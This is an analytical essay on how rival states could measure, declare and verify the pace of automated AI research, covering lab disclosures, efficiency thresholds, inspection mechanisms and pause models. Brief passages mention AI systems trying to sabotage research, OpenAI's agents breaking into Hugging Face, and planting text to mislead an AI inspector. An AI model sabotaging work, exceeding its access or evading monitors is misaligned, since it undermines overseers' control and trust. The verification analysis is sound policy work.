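### What laboratories could publish

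Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like to learn from AI companies, above all how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how companies divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and company accounts. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research, and A would learn little from these about the speed of improvement.

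Companies could improve outside estimates of efficiency by publishing how much computation went into each new model, and the EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computation it takes each year to reach a fixed test score. This measure can also mislead, because the computation needed to score 50 percent could fall every year while the best score anyone achieves stays at 75 percent.

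The distribution of a company's computing power among training, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers would expose a quiet reassignment of chips. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customer use, because a company that is simply growing will increase both. They consider the figure fairly easy to collect and highly sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running models for research. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of computing power its own models use for coding does not supply this figure, since the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

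Capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing, is easier to calculate. It should rise as machines take over work from people, but it also rises for other reasons. For example, a laboratory that spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on computing has a capital share of 70 percent. If it spends another $7 billion on one large training run, its capital share rises to 82 percent, even though machines have not taken over any more work.

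Headcount is also a poor guide, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. A laboratory could therefore keep hiring until AI can do every task. In October 2026, Anthropic published an internal study of its workforce. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among its new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The technical teams still grew, but their share of all staff fell from 61 to 56 percent because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. The company was expanding and reorganizing while it adopted AI, so the study cannot show how much of the change in hiring AI caused.

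Time records measure the work more directly. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts researchers' on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments or checking an AI's output. Anthropic's study has partial data of this kind. It found that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Without that waiting, the agents could in principle have done up to five times as much in the same sessions. A rival would want to know how quickly the waiting time is shrinking.

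Knowing the share of advances made by AI would help clarify the least-known part of the loop, but that share is hard to define. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. A laboratory that has just set agents to work on its code might truthfully report that they made most of the month's improvements, then find the next month that those improvements were the easy ones.

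The wish list also includes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be evidence on whether a fixed stock of chips would limit a laboratory with unlimited automated researchers, which the available data have not settled. Randomly assigning staff and computing to teams would give better evidence but cost much more than asking managers.

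| Figure | What it informs | Who publishes it now | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | The pace of improvement and the return to research | Outsiders, as rough estimates | Gains may appear only in very large training runs |
| Distribution of computing power | How much research effort comes from AI | Outsiders, for 2024; OpenAI, for the growth of one category | Companies draw the categories differently |
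| Capital share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | Nobody regularly | Rises with bigger training runs or dearer chips |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth of human effort | Anthropic, in part | May rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Researchers' use of time | Where people hold the work up | Anthropic, in part | Time spent does not measure output |
| Share of work that AI leads | How far automation has gone | Anthropic | Depends on how the company defines "leads" |
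| Share of advances made by AI | How much better models speed up research | Nobody regularly | Easy early finds inflate it |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | The same | Anthropic and METR | People judge their own speed badly |
| Success on real research tasks | What AI could take over next | OpenAI | The company chooses the tasks |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would suit a domestic regulator better than a rival state, because they can hide a large change at one laboratory. If one of B's ten laboratories raised the share of its research computing that runs its own models from 5 to 50 percent and the others stayed at 5, the average would rise only from 5 to 9.5 percent.

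### What developers have disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest step, AI "leads" the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines this as the AI completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic rated none of the work fully autonomous.

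At the next step down, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's work was at that step or higher, so the same records can give a figure of 26 percent or of over 90 percent, depending on the step chosen. A state that declared either figure without defining the step would tell its rival very little.

The index also does not translate directly into research speed. Suppose AI finishes the work it leads instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Going from 1 to 26 percent then makes research at most 1.35 times as fast, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the possible speed, from 10 times the original to 20. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could likewise speed up research dramatically while barely moving the metrics.

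OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Bodkin and colleagues list what the company reported, including how fast it runs experiments, how often its agents succeed and how often people had to step in. The term "intern" is somewhat generous, given that OpenAI estimated a success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours. More than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

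The 26 percent is a share of work done, and the intern claim describes what a system can do, so A couldn't use them to tell which company was further along. Both companies also rate themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and a state worried about alarming its rival would have reason to do the same.

Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace, measured from October 2025, is close to double but uses a different baseline. METR compared Anthropic's research with its own past pace, when staff already had some AI help, rather than with an estimated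 pace without AI.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's model development to the use of AI in research and found that growth in computing power did not explain it, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. Allowing for possible errors in the index, METR put the overall pace at between 1.3 and 3 times its former level. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers also have to take more than usual on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions.

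Some Anthropic employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls on the company's Slack in October, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They probably overestimated somewhat. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic risk report, cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But a person can also work much faster without the company doing so. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June, human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic.

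Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said what value of any figure would make it slow down. A would have to set its own alarm level, which requires some idea of which values are dangerous.

### An attempt to locate the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues offer the only rough answer so far. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and give a value for each of their three quantities in turn.

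They set the return to research at 1 because a 2024 estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, and staff numbers and experimental computing have also roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity, they compare models' scores with the computation used to train them. Each doubling of computation goes with about 4.5 more ECI points, and they assume the same for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

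The loop barely sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the laboratory's research effort, because doubled effort then doubles efficiency again. A doubling over 4.5 points is roughly 15 percent per point. On these numbers, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

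Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI sped engineers up, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. By this estimate, doubling efficiency yields about 48 percent more research effort, well short of another doubling.

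In its note on the paper, METR calls this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As in Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 9-fold a year, not 3-fold | 31% | 9% |
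| Engineers work twice as fast, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Engineers' labor is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Work was only 1.2 times as fast after the first 8 points | 15% | 15% for the last 8 points |

The conclusion reverses in the second row. If research effort triples each year, the estimate of 9 percent exceeds the threshold when efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year. The two published estimates that cover every stage of training are 3.5-fold and 10-fold, one below sevenfold and one above. A laboratory knows its own rate of efficiency growth much better than outsiders do, so this is probably the most valuable single number B could declare.

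The next three rows are reasons to expect slower improvement. If laboratories have been putting much more effort into running their own models, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, each gain in efficiency has taken more effort than the calibration assumes. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and METR's own survey of technical workers found speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' time is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain there speeds up the whole by much less if the rest of the budget goes to chips.

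The last row concerns timing, because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. If most of the gain came late, the most recent models could already have been at the threshold when the survey reported its fourfold speed-up. To reach the threshold on average over all 16 points, staff would have had to work nearly 12 times as fast. That is the highest figure in Anthropic's October polls, but it came from an informal vote by some employees about a newer model.

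The calibration is weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, and it doesn't rule out that the loop was above it. It estimates the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. This shortcut works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that to hold once self-improvement takes off, which is the case A fears.

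### Early warnings and late confirmations

Measuring a level takes one reading of a figure, measuring a rate takes two, and measuring a change in the rate takes at least three. Anthropic's 26 percent is a level of automation. Comparing it with February's figure gives the rate at which automation is spreading, not the rate at which models are improving. METR's 1.9 compares two rates of improvement, so it measures a change in the rate, which is the kind of figure A most wants.

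A faster pace does not by itself reveal a self-sustaining acceleration, since a laboratory can also speed up by adding people and chips. Suppose B's effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, with a return of 1, and B then starts raising its effort ninefold a year. Its efficiency growth rises until it is also ninefold a year, then levels off. On a logarithmic scale B's pace has doubled, much like Anthropic's, without any feedback from its models. To tell the two cases apart, A would need to know B's research inputs as well as its results, including what the extra effort consisted of.

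Most of the figures reveal an acceleration only after it has happened, and Chan and colleagues say this about many of their own metrics. A company changes its hiring after it learns to do without junior staff. Capital share changes with the annual budget. Efficiency gains show up once the new models exist. METR's study of Anthropic ended about a year after the acceleration it measured had begun.

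Staff surveys could not tell a loop at 9 percent from a loop at 15 percent early on, even if laboratories ran one with every new model. After a gain of one ECI point, staff productivity in the two loops would differ by only a few percent, which no survey could detect. After ten points, staff would be about 2.4 times as productive in the slower loop and 4 times as productive in the faster one. A careful study might find that difference, but by then the laboratory would have gone through several models.

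The better early signs are decisions that a laboratory has to make before its research can speed up, such as letting AI systems launch large training runs or change important code without approval. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of such permissions, but caution that a formal rule may not match what staff do. A sharp fall in the time agents spend waiting for people would also come before most of the results of faster research.

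The most informative early figure is probably the share of its research budget that B spends on running its own models, because Cunningham and colleagues' method turns it into a rough limit on the gain in research effort from each ECI point. They cite evidence that one more point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old model. Multiplying that percentage by the models' share of research spending gives the gain. At 30 percent, B would have to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach the 15 percent threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. If it spent 5 percent, the gain would be 1.5 percent per point.

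That evidence dates from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks, so the limit could be off by a good deal. It also assumes that B already gives its models as much computing power as is worthwhile. A laboratory that has just trained a model that is much better at research may not yet have given it any chips. B could truthfully declare 5 percent on the first of the month and move half its computing power to the new model by the tenth.

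## Checking research figures without giving away the research

Suppose B declares that its algorithmic efficiency tripled last year. A's inspector asks for evidence, and B shows her that a model that took 90 units of computation to train a year ago now takes 30. She could check a chip count by walking through the building, but to check this figure she has to compare two sets of training records that B wrote.

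### Why a rate is harder to check than a count

The answer depends on what counts as training. Suppose B's new method relies on practice material that an older model wrote, and producing that material took another 30 units of computation. If B counts that computation, training the new model took 60 units and efficiency rose only 1.5-fold. Both figures are defensible, so the inspector cannot call either one false unless A and B had agreed beforehand on what counts.

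The old record raises a different problem, because no inspector was present a year ago. If B writes that the old model took 60 units when it really took 90, its reported gain falls from threefold to twofold. After the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, it still had machines to count, but someone who doubts B's old record has nothing to count.

The inspector could avoid the records by having B train the model twice, once with each method, but she would then see the new method at work. Even this test would prove only that B can train the model with 30 units, and B may have a method that needs 10. The test makes it hard for a state to overstate its progress, because the method it demonstrates has to work, but a state can understate its progress by leaving its best method out. B could also leave chips off its list, but those are easier to trace because they come from a handful of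 manufacturers, while a few hundred lines of code need no outside supplier.

A verified rate also goes out of date sooner than a chip count. New chips take time to deliver and install, so last week's count is nearly right today, but the share of research that B's models lead can change on the day the laboratory installs a new model.

### What governments can find out at home

B's government can declare only what it knows, and under current rules governments learn very little about the pace of research inside companies.

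In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately from leading AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular but never finalized it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

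California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also send the state's emergency services office periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners. IFP found that neither the California law nor the New York law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

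The EU's AI Act covers one useful input, the amount of computation used for training. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document it and report it to the EU's AI Office on request. Above 10^25 operations, they must also notify the European Commission and assess systemic risks. But these duties generally begin when a model goes on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators ask companies that offer services to the public about their training data and algorithms, but exclude organizations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The Chinese government may well learn more through informal channels, but a foreign government could not tell how much.

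Some bills before the US Congress come closer to this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. By 29 November she had published a summary of the changes but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, without prompting, shows that it can materially speed up AI research. Washington would then know that a company had crossed that threshold, but not how fast the company's research was moving before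 or afterward.

Other bills would not cover the best model of a laboratory that keeps it for its own researchers. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

IFP's proposals respond to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their computing power, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and how often people step in when AI does a task. It would also place staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, inside the companies. But it recommends against legally requiring companies to disclose the research figures.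 The law would instead cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

Under this plan, Washington could require companies to report dangerous incidents, but it would rely on them to volunteer figures on the growth of algorithmic efficiency. CAISI's staff might see a lot firsthand, but a company could still stop publishing a figure whenever it became embarrassing or commercially valuable. A government can't promise a rival a yearly number that its own companies may withhold.

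### What inspectors could learn

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a much more demanding arrangement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the computation needed to train it. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Both countries would interview researchers, track where they work, and place their own auditors in high-risk organizations.

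*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms that could support restrictions on AI research. Scher designed them to detect forbidden research, where one proven case is enough to establish a violation. A and B would be using them to measure legal research, so they would need quantities.

Scher rates whistleblowers among the best ways to find a secret project. An American program pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families and void any contract that forbids them to speak. An insider could tell A that B's declared figures were false, or that a team had stopped writing its own code, but might not know how fast the whole laboratory was improving. Automation also leaves fewer potential informants, so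 this source weakens as B's research approaches the condition that A fears.

Interviews have the same limits, and even honest researchers judge their own speed badly. Polygraphs would not catch these errors because they are meant to detect deception, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that they do even that reliably.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who spent a year in B's laboratory would see how long agents wait for people and which decisions people still make. She could probably judge the extent of automation better than she could from any document, but she would also see the research itself.

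Records are less intrusive and provide weaker evidence. To address the problem of the unwitnessed baseline, B could keep a ledger of its code and training runs and give A a short digital fingerprint computed from it each month. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if B later alters an entry, the ledger no longer matches. A could then trust that next year's comparison used the figures B recorded this year, but could not know whether those records were complete or truthful. Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions sign statements of compliance, though he expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. If B's government wants the signatories to lie, they have little to fear from B's courts.

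An AI system could screen all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only the findings relevant to the agreement. To reassure a rival state, it could count how many new training methods enter the code each month and how many of them the laboratory's own models wrote. The count would be a poor measure of progress, because one method may be worth more than 50 others. Inspectors would also need to know that the review covered every change, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model or trained it to ignore relevant evidence.

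Reviewing the code of large training runs would get closer to what A wants. Any method that helps only at large scale would eventually have to run on a big cluster. A reviewer there could see when a laboratory first used the method and, with a comparison run, how much compute it saved. But this mechanism would expose more valuable secrets than any of the others.

Under a halt, any rise in B's evaluation scores that added computing power did not explain would be suspicious. If both states are allowed to improve their models, A would have to estimate how large a gain is normal, and Scher points out that researchers cannot yet predict well how inputs affect a model's abilities.

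The table covers most of the remaining mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it could show about pace | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on hiring, finance and communications | A sudden change in spending or staff | Software leaves few traces |
| Search warrants and challenge inspections | Notes and experiment logs from one site | They give one reading, usually after suspicion has arisen |
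| Sting operations | Whether chip owners rent to secret projects | They reveal willingness, not progress |
| Software that monitors employees' devices | How researchers divide their time | It follows people, while agents do a growing share of the work |
| Registration of research plans | How many experiments B intends to run | Plans do not predict results |
| Review before publication | What B is about to make public | B can keep its best results unpublished |
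| Monitoring of chip design and manufacture | How fast hardware will improve | It misses software |
| Review of training data | How much material AI generated | Methods for proving which data a model learned from are not ready |
| Power and memory readings from chips | The division between training and running models | Work for customers resembles work for researchers |
| Allowing only approved models to run | That no research-capable model is in use | Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities |

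Challenge inspections may not be a dependable check, even where a treaty provides for them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at short notice, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The draft agreement would allow at most 20 a year in any one country, and the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own soil.

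All these methods also have trouble with small experiments. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations used to build two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. He calls secret data centers the hardest problem for verification and is uncertain how well the whole system would work.

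Arms control offers one precedent for exchanging performance data. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. The treaty also restricted encryption of those signals, so each side could check the data it was given against what its own antennas had picked up. An AI laboratory's experiments don't broadcast any signals that a rival could use for such a check.

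### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Two rivals that cut their arms equally could keep the same balance of power and save money, yet rivals seldom make such cuts. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but the access that shows this also reveals the rival's weak points, such as where its forces are and how to attack them.

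An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to assure one side without endangering the other. If assurance requires revealing more than is safe, no agreement is possible, even when both governments want one. Coe and Vaynman find this obstacle among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors sought access that could also have helped the United States plan an attack. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites began the day after Iran declared its Isfahan plant. Nothing shows that the declaration led to the attack, but the timing is unlikely to encourage other states to open up.

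A state that reveals research data can teach a rival its methods. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. An inspector from A could memorize one, and A's laboratories could use it on chips they already own, whereas someone who learns the dimensions of a centrifuge still has to build thousands of them. A rival can also learn from a number alone. If B truthfully declares that it now trains a model with a tenth of the computation A needs, A's researchers learn that such a method exists and is worth looking for.

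A rival can also use the data to choose what to attack. A could use a breakdown of B's computing power by building to work out which of the six data centers matters most to research. It could use records of who approves large experiments to identify people worth recruiting or accounts worth breaking into. Knowing where to look would also help well-resourced states steal weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from AI companies, and IFP thinks these states can already do that.

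The draft agreement's provisions on secrecy and information sharing conflict. Reports on research must protect the secrets of people and states as far as possible, and inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the international body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Sharing everything makes sense for two governments that will not let an intermediary decide what they may know. For B, it means that anything the inspectors report can reach A.

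### Ways to reveal less

IFP answers some of these worries by arguing that most leading laboratories in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical measurements, so publishing them would not change the balance. That is plausible for the broad laws relating computation to capability. But figures A already knows cannot reassure it much. To be reassured, A would need figures it lacks, such as how quickly B's efficiency is growing. IFP makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

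B could hide sensitive details by reporting only combined figures. It could report, for example, that its laboratories together spend 20 percent of their research computing on running their own models. This would not reveal any research methods, but a combined figure protects individual companies poorly when there are few of them. If three laboratories use 300,000 chips for research and A knows that two of them use 120,000 and 90,000, it can work out the third by subtraction. An average could also hide one fast laboratory, so B could declare the highest figure for any laboratory without naming it. Someone would still have to check every laboratory behind the combined figure or the maximum. Cryptographers can add up secret numbers without anybody seeing them, but this does not establish that the companies entered true numbers.

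A trusted third party could check the figures and report only the result. The IAEA works roughly this way, and its staff face criminal penalties if they leak confidential information. In AI, few neutral people have the expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the most advanced models. An inspector who can tell whether a training method is new probably belongs to that smaller group and may well have worked for one of the rivals.

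American proposals for outside evaluators would not fill this role either. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department review each large developer and report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such evaluators could give Washington figures it now lacks, but Beijing would have little reason to trust people who answer to the American government. Evaluators may also be captured by the companies they examine, warns a paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported. Bogen adds that testers cannot change a company's behavior by themselves, but this matters less than capture for a declaration,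 because the evaluator only has to get the number right.

The most promising idea may be to have machines inspect the data and show people only the answer. IFP describes two techniques that could work together. In a spot check, a computer reruns a small random sample of B's recorded jobs to see whether the results match the log. If B had falsified 1 percent of the entries, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. An AI inspector would then read a sample of the jobs inside B's data center, report a minimal answer and erase its memory. A sample of 1,000 randomly chosen chip-hours would be enough to estimate the share of B's computing that goes to automated research to within about three percentage points. If the inspector may answer only with a whole percentage, its report has 101 possible values, too few to convey a training method.

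This would give A one of the most useful early figures while revealing few secrets. It would cover only the chips that B declared, and only their use on the sampled days. Both governments would also have to trust the same AI model. A would worry that B had planted text among its jobs to mislead the model, or had disguised research as work for customers, while B would worry about what else the model might transmit. According to IFP, none of these technologies is mature, and even by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying how others use AI chips. IFP recommends test clusters on which teams would try to cheat on mock agreements undetected, and suggests that the United States and China start discussing in their new dialogue which tools each would accept.

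## Warning time and the fear of being overtaken

Even if A could check every research figure that B declared, it would still need time to act on what it learned. Its *response window* runs from the start of a secret advance by B to the moment when that advance becomes decisive. As with inspections in Iran, the worst case is an advance that starts the day after a report, so A is safe only if

wait for the next report + time to check it + time to decide + time to respond < response window

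Suppose a tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency would let B overwhelm A's defenses. If efficiency triples every year, that rise takes about 25 months. If it begins just after a yearly report, A would be ready after 18 months: 12 until the next report, three to check it, and three to decide and respond. But if B automates its research and efficiency starts to grow 81-fold a year (four times as fast on a logarithmic scale), the tenfold rise takes just over six months, and B finishes before its next report is due. The two states would have to set a reporting interval short enough to give A time to respond to the fastest advance B could make, and A doesn't know how fast that is.

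### A pause that gets harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both states agree to stop improving their AI, and finds that the response window still shrinks. This happens even though A's task looks easier under a pause, since inspectors could treat any improvement as a violation.

In the model, A is six months ahead of B. B advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from A, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of B's progress at the start. If A stops and B continues, B gains less from diffusion each month as the gap narrows, until it has to rely on its own, much slower research. B therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

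When both states stop research, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, a secret program in B could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. B's catch-up time falls by only about half, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion. The table compares Gan's catch-up times with an illustrative reaction time of seven months for A: three between reports, two to check, and two to decide and restart research.

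| Months into the pause | B's catch-up time (months) | Time A has to spare (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.3 too late |

An accurate declaration of both sides' best models would be the same in every row.

Gan also asks how long both governments would choose to keep the pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If A catches B in time, A restarts the race and B gets 1.0. B gains nothing by cheating if A has at least a 32 percent chance of catching it, because B's expected payoff from cheating is then at most about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0).

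As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a violation and must search more intensively to keep the same 32 percent chance of finding it. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring rises from 0.86 for each government at the start to 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. A pause is worth only 1.5 more to each government than a race, so after month 18.9 neither would do enough monitoring to deter the other. The next table gives the last month in which the agreement holds, for different monitoring costs and different delays before A can restart its research.

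| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | never | never | never |

After month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, B could not catch up before the pause ended. At the baseline cost, each month of delay in A's response shortens the agreement by about four months.

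This standard of deterrence is also weak, since a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. If A insisted on a 90 percent chance of catching B, monitoring would cost 5.2 at the start, more than three times what the pause is worth. The model covers B's incentive to cheat, but a government that fears for its survival may care more about whether B would succeed if it cheated.

The result of month 18.9 depends on assumed inputs. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to national survival and strategic control. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If B had as much computing power as A but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the two governments would never agree to a pause. If A could also gain a decisive lead by cheating for 12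 months, its own growing stock of chips would end the agreement at month 12.4.

A higher estimate of the danger can also weaken the agreement. The chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is far higher in the scenario than in Gan's game. At the higher figure, A would at first rather let B overtake it than restart the race. B would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter B. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and A's threat to restart becomes credible after about six months. Under these assumptions, the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

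Gan also counts B's advance as decisive once B passes the level at which A stopped. But in his simulation, A could wait 36 months while B advanced and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. B's cheating would therefore not be decisive if only finishing first mattered. For these reasons, the date is a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it appears in every variant in which A has a window.

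### When accurate figures lead to an attack

A might attack B even with enough time and accurate figures. War destroys lives and resources, so two states that fight could both have done better by agreeing beforehand to divide what was in dispute according to their chances of winning. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

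One cause of war is private information that states have a motive to misrepresent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it. In such a dispute, a declaration that outsiders could verify might prevent a war.

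Fearon's other reason is the *commitment problem*. No authority can hold a state to its promises, so a rising state cannot bind itself to keep treating its rival well once it becomes the stronger of the two. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when neither side has any secrets. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless. According to Fearon, the declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack.

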